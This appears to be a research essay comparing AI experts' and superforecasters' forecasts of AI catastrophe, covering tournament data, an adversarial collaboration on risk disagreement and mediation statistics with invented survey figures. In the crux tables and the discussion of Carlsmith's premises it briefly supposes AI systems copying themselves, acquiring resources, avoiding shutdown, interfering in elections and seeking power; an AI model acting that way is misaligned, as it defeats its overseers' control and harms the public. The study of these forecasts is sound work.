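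The experts gave AGI an 87% chance of arriving by 2100 and catastrophe a 12% chance, while the superforecasters gave 74.8% and 2.1%. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by its probability of AGI gives a conditional risk of about 14% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters. If the superforecasters had kept their conditional risk but adopted the experts' probability of AGI, their forecast of catastrophe would have risen from 2.1% to 2.5%. The reverse change would have lowered the experts' forecast from 12% to 10.3%.

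Only five domain experts answered the AGI question, compared with about 30 superforecasters. The standard deviation of the experts' estimates roughly tripled during the tournament, while that of the superforecasters' estimates fell by 42%. When Hadshar includes experts from other fields, for a total of 12 to 15, the median for 2030 drops from 9% to 3%. Timelines would then account for 31% of the 2030 gap instead of 62%. The medians for 2050 and 2100 barely change (45.5% and 85%).

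A second estimate doesn't rely on those five people. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses each group's forecasts of AI spending and algorithmic progress as inputs to Epoch AI's model of when transformative AI will arrive. The experts' forecasts produce a 49% chance of arrival by 2050 and 74% by 2100, and the superforecasters' produce 38% and 66%. The ratios between the two groups, 1.3 for 2050 and 1.1 for 2100, are even smaller than the ones from the Bostrom question. However, the rest of the model is the same for both groups, so the comparison leaves out any disagreement about how much computing power transformative AI needs.

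### If early arrival is worse

This split understates the role of timelines, as it did for Carla and Dev, if the experts' dates fall in more dangerous years.

The next table allows for this by assuming that both groups agree about how dangerous AGI would be at each date and differ only in when they expect it. In their answers to the Bostrom question, the experts gave a 9% probability to AGI arriving by 2030, 37% to the two decades after that and 41% to the second half of the century, while the superforecasters gave 1%, 19.5% and 54.3%. The table spreads these probabilities evenly within each period and applies several estimates of the danger at each date. Two of these, the Metaculus forecasts and McAleese's straight line, were used earlier to test the effect of changing timelines.

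| How the danger depends on the date | Ratio from timing alone | Share of the 2100 gap |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every arrival date | 1.2 | 9% |
| Lower for later arrivals, as on Metaculus | 1.4 | 21% |
| Builds up with every year after arrival | 1.5 | 23% |
| One point lower for each year of delay, as in McAleese's model | 1.9 | 38% |

In the version where danger builds up, the risk depends on how long the world lives with AGI before 2100. This averages about 39 years with the experts' dates and 26 with the superforecasters', which gives the ratio of 1.5.

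None of these comes near the observed ratio of 5.6, and even extreme assumptions fall short of it. If both groups believed that AGI before 2030 means certain catastrophe, AGI between 2030 and 2050 carries an 8% risk, and later AGI is harmless, the experts' dates would give their actual forecast of 12%. The superforecasters' dates would give 2.6%, still above their actual forecast of 2.13%. No shared view of the danger can close the remaining gap, because this one already puts as much of the risk as possible on the earliest arrivals, where the groups' dates differ most. The experts' forecasts were also far from this view, since they gave AGI by 2030 a 9% chance and catastrophe by 2030 a 0.35% chance.

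### Assuming AGI by 2070

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if AGI had arisen by 2070. Seventy-eight superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. AGI here meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change caused by AI.

The median superforecaster said 1% and the median expert said 6%. In the main tournament, the superforecasters who answered this survey had given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, and the experts had given 2%. Sharing the assumption reduced the ratio between the groups from 8.9 to 6, which removes about 18% of the gap on a log scale. In percentage points, the gap grew from 1.8 to 5.

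These participants also estimated the chance of AGI by 2070, with a median of 20% for experts and 13% for superforecasters. Multiplying each median by that group's conditional risk gives 1.2% and 0.13%, a ratio of 9.2, close to the 8.9 implied by the two groups' original forecasts. The difference in their chances of AGI arriving again accounts for about a fifth of the gap. This agrees reasonably well with the estimates for catastrophe, which came from a different question and more experts.

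The follow-up question didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Both medians match the main tournament's figures for extinction from any cause, though the expert figure there included experts from every field. Some participants may therefore have counted other causes, such as nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimate for AI alone would then be below 1%, and assuming AGI by 2070 might have changed their estimate less than it seems.

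The groups' estimates were proportionally much closer with a later deadline. Given AGI by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and experts put it at 7%. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 tripled the superforecasters' estimate but raised the experts' by only a sixth. Both groups were assuming AGI by the same date, so their timelines can't explain this difference. Superforecasters seem to have expected any extinction to come longer after AGI than experts did, or to have allowed more for other dangers in the 22nd century.

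### A more demanding milestone

The tournament's strongest support for the timelines explanation comes from a question about economic growth. Participants estimated the probability that world GDP would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median was 25% among five AI experts and 2.75% among superforecasters, a ratio of about 9. If the danger came only with growth this fast, that difference would be more than enough to explain the whole gap in catastrophe forecasts.

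The follow-up survey used the same threshold to define transformative AI. Assuming that it had arrived by 2070, the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. This threefold gap is about half the original gap on a log scale.

Participants' answers about growth are hard to trust, though. In the follow-up survey, the AI experts gave a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, but only a 5% chance that growth would pass the same threshold by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, since the period to 2100 includes every year up to 2070. The experts apparently took "transformative AI" to mean something more likely than a year of 15% growth. The arrival ratio for the follow-up respondents is either 4 or 1.7, depending on which of these answers we use.

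It is also doubtful whether a disagreement about growth is a disagreement about timelines. Two people can expect equally capable systems in the same year and still disagree about whether regulation, caution and slow adoption will keep economic growth near its historical rate. Karger thinks this second disagreement was an important source of the difference in risk forecasts, and says the groups had fairly similar views about capabilities. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from how powerful people thought AI would be this century. Astral Codex Ten suggests that many superforecasters expected AGI but not superintelligence, which the tournament didn't ask about. If that is right, the answers to the Bostrom question understate how far apart the groups were on the kind of AI that worries people.

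### Progress forecasts and worry

If timelines caused the gap, the most worried participants should have expected faster AI progress than the least worried ones. The organisers compared the third of participants who gave the highest estimates of AI risk with the third who gave the lowest, and found very few short-run questions on which the two groups' median forecasts were far apart. Karger says that experts' forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training run had little relation to their forecasts of risk.

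Superforecasters and experts also gave nearly the same forecasts of AI performance in 2030 on three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The institute's report concludes that the superforecasters' lower risk estimates weren't mainly due to expecting AI progress to stall.

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon face embarrassment over the result. The strong believers also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk.

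Agreement about 2030 benchmarks doesn't prove agreement about AGI. Karger says an exponential curve looks much like a flat line at its start, so two people can predict the same test scores for 2030 and have very different expectations for 2045. The gap in the AGI forecasts for 2050 suggests that this happened. The agreement on benchmarks still counts against the idea that worried people expected faster progress across the board. The results so far also can't settle who was right about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

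### A check against the 2026 panel

LEAP gives a rough ceiling on how much of the gap could come from beliefs about the next few years. Its experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher under rapid progress to 2030 than under slow progress. If everyone in the tournament had agreed with those risk estimates, but every expert had been certain of rapid progress and every superforecaster certain of slow progress, the experts' estimate would have been five times the superforecasters'. The observed ratios were higher, at 5.6 for catastrophe and 7.9 for extinction.

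A ratio of five is fairly close to 5.6, but nobody was certain enough about the pace of progress to produce it. If AGI by 2030 counts as rapid progress and everything else as slow, the tournament experts' 9% chance of rapid progress and the superforecasters' 1% give total risks of 2.7% and 2.1%, a ratio of only 1.3. This calculation uses estimates of the danger from different people four years later, after a great deal of AI progress, and it ignores disagreement about what happens after 2030.

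### What the medians hide

All these calculations treat each group as if it were one person who gave every median answer. That can go badly wrong. Consider three invented superforecasters:

- one gives AGI by 2100 a 10% chance and the conditional risk as 20%, for a total of 2%;
- one gives 75% and 3%, for a total of 2.25%;
- one gives 95% and 2%, for a total of 1.9%.

The person with the median total estimate doubts that AGI will come at all. If that person used the experts' 87% probability of arrival, their estimate would rise from 2% to 17%. But the median probability of arrival is 75%, so a calculation from the medians would wrongly show that arrival hardly matters. The horizon test would have the same flaw, because it would count doubt that AGI will come as a belief that AGI poses little danger. Matching each participant's own answers would avoid the problem, but only about a third of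 the superforecasters and a sixth of the AI experts answered the Bostrom question.

The answers were also very skewed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* shows that some participants, mostly superforecasters, put the probability of extinction at exactly zero. A median handles zeros better than an average on a log scale, but it can change a lot when a few people leave the sample. For example, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% in the full group and 0.225% among those who answered the follow-up survey.

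The gap also depends on which experts we count. Among the fifth of participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was 3% for experts and 1.82% for superforecasters. That ratio of 1.6 is far smaller than any we got above by changing the dates, but it comes from only five experts. Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting other people's forecasts, because they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

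### Since 2022

These forecasts are four years old. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most didn't want to change their forecasts. But on Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Astral Codex Ten expected the superforecasters to change their estimates less, because most had already accepted that AGI would come by 2100 and doubted that it would be catastrophic.

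The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results from LEAP suggest that the difference in timelines has disappeared. It is less clear whether the difference in risk estimates has changed. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, between the tournament superforecasters' 0.73% and the tournament experts' 5%. But LEAP's experts are a broader group than the tournament's, so their lower figure doesn't show that AI specialists have become less worried. METR's small pilot survey in 2025 still found a large gap between experts and superforecasters on extreme events.

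## What divides people who agree on when advanced AI will arrive?

People who think advanced AI is equally likely to arrive this century can still disagree greatly about how dangerous it is. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people on opposite sides try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds.

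### Eleven against eleven

The sceptics had all taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and stood out for the quality of their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. They began their search for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

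Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

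An *existential catastrophe* meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A takeover by AI that left most people alive would usually not count. The median probabilities that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 were:

| Group | At the start | At the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
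| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

After two months of discussion, every sceptic still gave a lower estimate than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

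The label "sceptic" is slightly misleading, because several of the sceptics described themselves as concerned about AI, and one said that a 1% risk would be high.

### The same forecast for powerful AI

In a survey during the project, the median concerned participant gave *powerful AI* an 88% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 90%. The survey defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. These figures come from the project's 22 participants, although 80,000 Hours attributes the agreement to the tournament's experts and superforecasters. In the tournament, the experts were more confident than the superforecasters that AGI would arrive by 2100.

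This is the closest to a comparison of people with matched timelines. The organisers chose people for their opposite views about risk. If those views came from different beliefs about whether powerful AI would arrive in time to do harm this century, the two groups should have differed on that too. Instead, the sceptics were very slightly more confident that it would arrive. If powerful AI does arrive, the risk works out at about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics, a ratio of about 170, which is as large as the ratio between their total estimates.

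The concerned group may still have expected powerful AI decades earlier within the century, so the match isn't complete. But in the Metaculus forecasts of risk by year of arrival, the risk is only about halved if AGI arrives after 2060 instead of in the 2030s. A few decades of delay could produce a gap this large only if risk fell much more steeply with later arrival, as it does on McAleese's straight line.

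### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their findings around four possible reasons for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other. Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the superforecasters barely knew the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful sceptics.

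At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side. The concerned group gave nearly the same arguments for low risk as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is difficult, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain the concerned group's case that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and that competition tempts developers to be careless. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

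The Forecasting Research Institute considers this moderate evidence against a simple failure to communicate. But a reader of its summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. Some of the concerned group had noticed this argument's importance during the project, so the omission suggests that the sceptics could repeat the other side's claims about AI without fully understanding how it reasoned from them.

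### What could happen by 2030

Another possible reason was that the groups expected different things from AI in the next few years. To test this, participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, events by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the risk. Participants made quick forecasts on 33 questions and spent longer on four others. For each question, they estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.

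The medians for four of these events show how little a shared view of AI capabilities would help:

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The milestone in AI coding | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| An AI system intervenes in a democratic election on its own initiative and heavily influences the result | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% |
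| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |

The sceptics expected slightly more progress in coding and maths than the concerned group did. If both groups assumed that progress, the concerned group's estimates of catastrophe would still be around 200 times the sceptics'. If they assumed instead that AI had interfered in an election or could evade shutdown, the ratio would fall to 20 or 25, because the sceptics would raise their estimates about tenfold. The sceptics would change their minds after seeing dangerous behaviour, and most of them didn't treat skill at coding or maths as evidence of it.

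The question about copying, resources and shutdown was the best one the project found for bringing the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this by pairing sceptics with people from the concerned group. In a typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9% (all names are aliases). Blake thought evaluators had a 15% chance of finding these abilities by the end of 2030, and Yael thought 31.5%.

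If evaluators found them, Yael would become more worried and the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points. If they didn't, Yael would become less worried and the gap would shrink to about 19. Weighted by how likely the pair thought each outcome was, the expected gap is only about one point smaller than at the start, a reduction of roughly 5%. Most of this reduction comes from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators don't find them.

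These conditional answers are unstable. Participants twice estimated the risk of existential catastrophe following two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. The median among concerned participants was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The same incidents therefore raised the group's original estimate in one case and slightly lowered it in the other. The lower answer could be reasonable, since early disasters might frighten governments into acting, but with a change this large, we can learn little from small differences between the cruxes.

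### From powerful AI to harm

The groups were much further apart on what would follow powerful AI. Participants named the year, if any, in which they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

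The sceptics therefore expected powerful AI this century but a wait of several hundred years before it dominated the world. They gave several reasons:

- Doing 95% of cognitive tasks may leave a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- Machines may find physical skills harder to acquire than intellectual ones, and controlling resources takes physical skills.
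- AI may run short of useful training data before it can compete with people in every domain.
- People may decide against using powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive.

The concerned group thought that human-level AI would speed up AI research and soon produce something far more capable. They also doubted that AI would need robots, since it could act through computer systems or get people to act for it.

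The 405-year difference partly reflects views about whether people will keep control of AI, because the displacement question is about power as well as ability. Someone who expects people to keep very capable AI under control has to give a late date or answer "never", however soon they expect the technology. The 2450 median is therefore partly a forecast of safety, so using it to explain low risk estimates would be circular. Rosenberg and colleagues do, however, list timelines to AI that surpasses people in all relevant domains among the main causes of the dispute.

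People who expect AGI soon may still think it could take decades to become dangerous. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He then estimates how long it would take to get from there to a "point of no return", after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than three years, 50% that it takes less than ten, and 25% that it takes more than 50. AI would probably need to be superhuman and widely used to reach that point, and he expects regulation to slow its spread. So even someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2034 could give a 25% chance that the point of no return comes after 2084.

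### A thousand years

The survey also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, or very low well-being, defined as a median score below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
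| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expected almost all of the harm to come this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. When we add up the estimates for each period, the concerned group's total is 4.6 times the sceptics' by 2100 and 1.9 times by 2200. By 3023 the ratio is between 1 and 1.3, depending on whether we add the medians or use the direct answers about the whole thousand years.

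Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so their disagreement about timing is mostly over how soon harm would follow. The horizon test would still classify this as a disagreement about when AI arrives.

The groups may have had different disasters in mind, though. When the medians for each outcome before 2100 are added together, extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total but less than 1% of the sceptics'. Most of the sceptics' total comes from outcomes with very low well-being, some of them caused by people deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by building a surveillance state. The sceptics gave such outcomes a higher probability than the concerned group did. The groups weren't asked about extinction alone after 2100, so their agreement over a thousand years could mean that the sceptics expect extinction later or a different kind of bad future.

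### Multiplying the premises

One way to find where people disagree about catastrophe is to split the argument for it into premises, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for power-seeking AI. His first premise is that people will be able to build AI systems that are powerful and can plan. Later premises include that such systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and that people will permanently lose control of them.

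One sceptic in the project gave an estimate of 0.2% when asked directly, but multiplying their answers to Carlsmith's questions gave about 0.002%. They then lowered their direct estimate only to 0.1%, still about 50 times the multiplied figure. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because 2100 was so far away and partly because they disliked forecasting 0%.

The survey of outcomes by 2100 allows a similar calculation for both groups. It asked separately whether powerful AI would be developed, whether people would deploy it widely and whether it would cause extinction. The first row of this table is the premise about arrival, and the others cover what happens afterwards:

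| Premise, by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People develop powerful AI | 88% | 90% | 0.98 |
| If so, they deploy it widely | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |
| If so, it leads to extinction | 18% | 0.09% | about 210 |
| All three | 15.5% | 0.06% | about 260 |

On a log scale, the last premise accounts for about 97% of the gap, deployment for nearly all the rest and arrival for none. These figures are rough, because medians for separate outcomes don't have to add up to 100%, and the sceptics' medians add up to only about 78%. But no plausible correction to the first two rows would come near a factor of 200.

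The last premise covers three routes to extinction. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 18 for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, 300 for AI causing it by accident and 800 for AI causing it intentionally. They disagreed more about routes that depended less on human malice. This fits their written arguments, many of which were about what goals AI systems would pursue. The concerned group thought that an AI pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to take resources from people or stop them interfering. The sceptics replied that only a tiny fraction of possible goals require everyone's death, and that deception and violence carry disadvantages and risks for an AI, as they do for people.

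The two groups also disagreed about whether anyone would survive. Sceptics argued that a disaster elsewhere might not reach remote towns or subsistence farmers in places such as Papua New Guinea. Concerned participants answered that a system able to transform the world could find those people too. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, and the median sceptic gave 1%. That ratio of 32 is much smaller than the ratio for existential catastrophe, so disagreement about how hard it is to kill everyone explains part of the gap. The groups were still far apart on a disaster that could leave billions alive.

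### Transformative growth

The two groups did disagree about economic growth. The question used the tournament's threshold of more than 15% growth in world output in a single year, but with a deadline of 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, and the two groups' forecasts did not overlap. Across all 22 people, the correlation between this forecast and the risk estimate was 0.72, much stronger than the correlation between AGI dates and risk at the Summit on Existential Security.

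Part of that strength comes from how the organisers chose the participants. They recruited people from both ends of the range of risk estimates and almost nobody from the middle, which makes any difference between the groups look like a strong correlation across individuals. If everyone assumed the growth would happen, the median risk estimates would be 26% and 0.5%. The ratio between them would be about 50, down from 250 at the start of the project, which is a little over a quarter lower on a log scale.

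The date of transformative growth is a poor proxy for when danger will arrive, because participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no effect. The concerned group also split, five to six. The question counted only output from AI under human control, so some participants took such growth as a sign that control was working.

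### Which arguments to trust

The last explanation Rosenberg and colleagues considered was that the groups think differently about the future in general. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, including large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

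People who agree on when advanced AI will arrive can still reach different estimates of risk because they multiply different probabilities. Teshi, a concerned participant, described two styles of reasoning. In one, extinction requires several things to go wrong, so multiplying their probabilities gives a low risk. In the other, survival requires several things to go right, so multiplying their probabilities gives a low chance of survival. With invented numbers, four steps to extinction at 50% each give a risk of about 6%, while three requirements for survival at 70% each give a 34% chance of survival and a risk of 66%. The results differ widely even though none of the individual probabilities is extreme.

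Each group also trusted people like its own members. If at least three of five named AI alignment researchers said they had halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgement they respected would change their minds only for a good reason.

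One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether the concerned group, which trusted long theoretical arguments about AI, also trusted them on other subjects. Another suggested that the group had little choice, because nobody has built AGI and someone who expects it to end badly has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to history.

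A third reader accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people selected for accurate forecasting. I think this is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 50%, but a weaker reason to go as low as 0.1%, because the sceptics' forecasting records come mostly from questions that resolve within about two years, and an estimate that low is also a confident claim about the distant future.

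### People who don't fit the pattern

Some people in the project gave answers that don't fit a simple link between faster progress and higher risk. Flint, a sceptic, put the chance that by 2030 a robot could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions at 75%, while Yael put it at 33%. Yet Flint put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.1%, and Yael put it at 17.5%. Flint's estimate of the risk wouldn't change if the robot succeeded. Flint argued that extinction would need a long chain of events with the worst result at nearly every step, and asked why an AI would bother to kill people who were irrelevant to it. Flint also expected a long wait before strong AI had access to major systems, so the example shows an expectation of fast progress in one skill rather than short timelines in every sense.

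The contrast between Stella and Vincent is sharper, because both belonged to the concerned group. Stella thought transformative growth by 2070 more likely than not, at 52%, and Vincent gave it 35%. If timelines to an AI-driven economy decided how worried people were, Stella should have been the more worried of the two. But their answers imply a total risk of about 10% for Stella and 30% for Vincent:

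- Stella: 52% × 1% + 48% × 19.8% ≈ 10%
- Vincent: 35% × 60% + 65% × 13.9% ≈ 30%

Stella reasoned that the growth would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, so a catastrophe would require those methods of control to fail on a later system and the earlier systems to be unable to help. Vincent thought that AI useful enough to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world. Vincent also expected companies to take a long time to adopt new systems, so growth could stay gradual even as AI became very dangerous.

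Generalist forecasters don't all give low estimates. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before advanced AI. That is about 12 times the tournament superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, but the two figures describe different events, since a takeover might not kill many people.

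Even so, disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive can't explain much of the twelvefold gap between the overall risk estimates of the Samotsvety forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters. If the Samotsvety forecasters had been certain that it would arrive by 2100, their estimate of the risk given arrival would be 25%, and any doubt about arrival would make it higher. The superforecasters' equivalent estimate was about 3%. Greater confidence in arrival could explain a factor of at most 1.3, though earlier expected dates could explain more if the forecasters thought haste made AI more dangerous. The Samotsvety forecasters may also have spent longer thinking about AI, or known more about the technology, than the superforecasters.

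## Does technical engagement still predict risk once timelines are held fixed?

No published study appears to have combined, in one statistical model, how closely people work with or study AI, when they expect it to reach a stated level, and how likely they think a catastrophe is. The adversarial collaboration matched its two sides on their expectations of advanced AI by 2100, but the organisers picked people for their views on risk, so the result can't show how closeness to the technology affects those views.

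The closest evidence, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, suggests that the answer depends on the kind of engagement. Safety researchers were far more worried than other experts, while people who work on AI in industry were no more worried than academics.

### Splitting an effect in two

Psychologists have a standard method for asking how much of an effect runs through a mediator. Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*, set it out as three regressions, which estimate how much one variable changes, on average, with others. For AI risk they would estimate:

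- how much timelines shorten as engagement rises;
- how much risk estimates rise with engagement, ignoring timelines (the total effect);
- how much risk estimates rise with engagement and with shorter timelines when both are in the same equation.

Suppose a survey produced the following results, which are invented. They are in standard units, so an effect of 1 would mean that one standard deviation more of the cause goes with one standard deviation more of the result. Engagement shortens timelines by 0.30. Among equally engaged people, shorter timelines raise risk estimates by 0.25. The total effect of engagement on risk estimates is 0.20. Then:

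- Indirect effect: 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075
- Residual effect: 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125

Timelines would account for 37.5% of the effect of technical engagement on risk estimates. If those estimates had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, as they did at the Summit on Existential Security, someone one standard deviation more engaged than average would put the risk 4.8 points higher. Timelines would account for 1.8 of those points, and a 3-point difference would remain between people who expect AI at the same time.

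A small survey would measure these effects badly. Baron and Kenny give a formula for the standard error of the indirect effect, where a and b are the two links in the chain and s is the standard error of each:

√(b²s_a² + a²s_b² + s_a²s_b²)

With 111 people, the standard error of the indirect effect is about 0.038, so its 95% interval runs from near 0 to 0.15. The interval for the residual effect runs from −0.06 to 0.31.

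By the traditional criteria, which researchers often use, timelines count as a mediator if both links and the total effect are statistically significant and the residual effect is not. The invented survey of 111 people would meet these criteria even though most of the effect doesn't run through timelines, only because the sample is too small for the residual to be significant. A survey would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a residual of 0.125. Baron and Kenny advise looking at the size of the coefficients as well as their significance.

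### When the date is a poor measure

The calculation so far assumes that people report the year they believe in, but real answers are noisier. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, changing only the question format moved the average date for high-level machine intelligence by 17 years. Even a carefully considered median year gives little information about the chance of arrival in the next five years.

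Noise in reported timelines makes the residual effect of engagement look too large. Suppose an engineer and an economist both write "2035", but after more thought the engineer would have said 2032 and the economist 2039. Comparing their risk estimates then doesn't hold their actual timelines fixed. Since engaged people in this example expect AI sooner on average, the more engaged of two people who write the same year will usually be the one who really expects it sooner. Some of the effect of timelines is therefore counted as an effect of engagement.

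Statisticians measure this noise using *reliability*, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If the timelines question has a reliability of 0.6, noise multiplies every correlation with timelines by √0.6, or about 0.77, and dividing by that number corrects for this.

The observed correlation between engagement and short timelines is 0.30, and the one between short timelines and risk estimates works out at 0.25 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.2875. The corrected correlations are 0.387 and 0.371. The corrected effect of timelines on risk estimates, among equally engaged people, is

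(0.371 − 0.20 × 0.387) / (1 − 0.387²) ≈ 0.346.

The indirect effect becomes 0.387 × 0.346 ≈ 0.134, or 67% of the total rather than 37.5%, and the residual falls from 0.125 to 0.066. If the reliability were as low as 0.43, the residual would be zero, and measurement error would account for all of the apparent effect of engagement among people with the same timelines.

Baron and Kenny point out that this bias grows with the strength of the mediator. So the better the timelines explanation is, the more a noisy survey will understate it. Noise in the measure of engagement biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but less. If that measure also had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected share would be 62.5%.

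### What would have to be true

Suppose somebody ran this survey with perfect measurements. The result would still describe causes only under some demanding conditions.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines the indirect effect as a difference between two outcomes for the same person. For a machine-learning engineer, it is the difference between the risk estimate they actually give and the one they would give if they knew everything the job has taught them about the danger but had the timelines they would have held in another career. Nobody can observe the second estimate, so researchers have to infer it from other people.

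That inference is valid if engagement is as good as random among people with the same background, and timelines are as good as random among people with the same background and engagement. Imai and colleagues call this assumption *sequential ignorability*. They stress that no data can confirm it directly, even when an experimenter has randomly assigned the first variable.

In their example, an experiment on television news, students watched a report that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. The researchers wanted to know whether the report changed students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about order. But conservative students may care more about order and, in some cases, also be more sympathetic to such groups. Concern for order and tolerance of the Klan would then be correlated because of ideology, whichever report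 students had watched.

A general outlook could do the same for AI. Heninger suspected that this outlook was a sense of how bad things look. It could also be a belief that technology changes the world quickly and violently, which would lead people to give both early dates and high estimates of risk.

Imai and colleagues recommend working out how strong such a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In the invented survey, let a general outlook that has nothing to do with engagement shorten timelines by some amount, in standard units, and raise risk estimates by the same amount. The table gives the share of the effect of engagement that really runs through timelines, after allowing for both outlook and noise:

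| Reliability of the timelines question | No effect of outlook | Outlook effect of 0.3 | Outlook effect of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.5% | 23% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 48% | 31% | 18% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 46% | 30% |

The same three survey results are compatible with anything from 11% to 67%. An unmeasured outlook makes timelines look more important than they are, and a noisy question about timelines makes them look less important. These errors may roughly cancel, but a researcher can't assume they do without knowing how reliable the question is and how strong the outlook's effect is.

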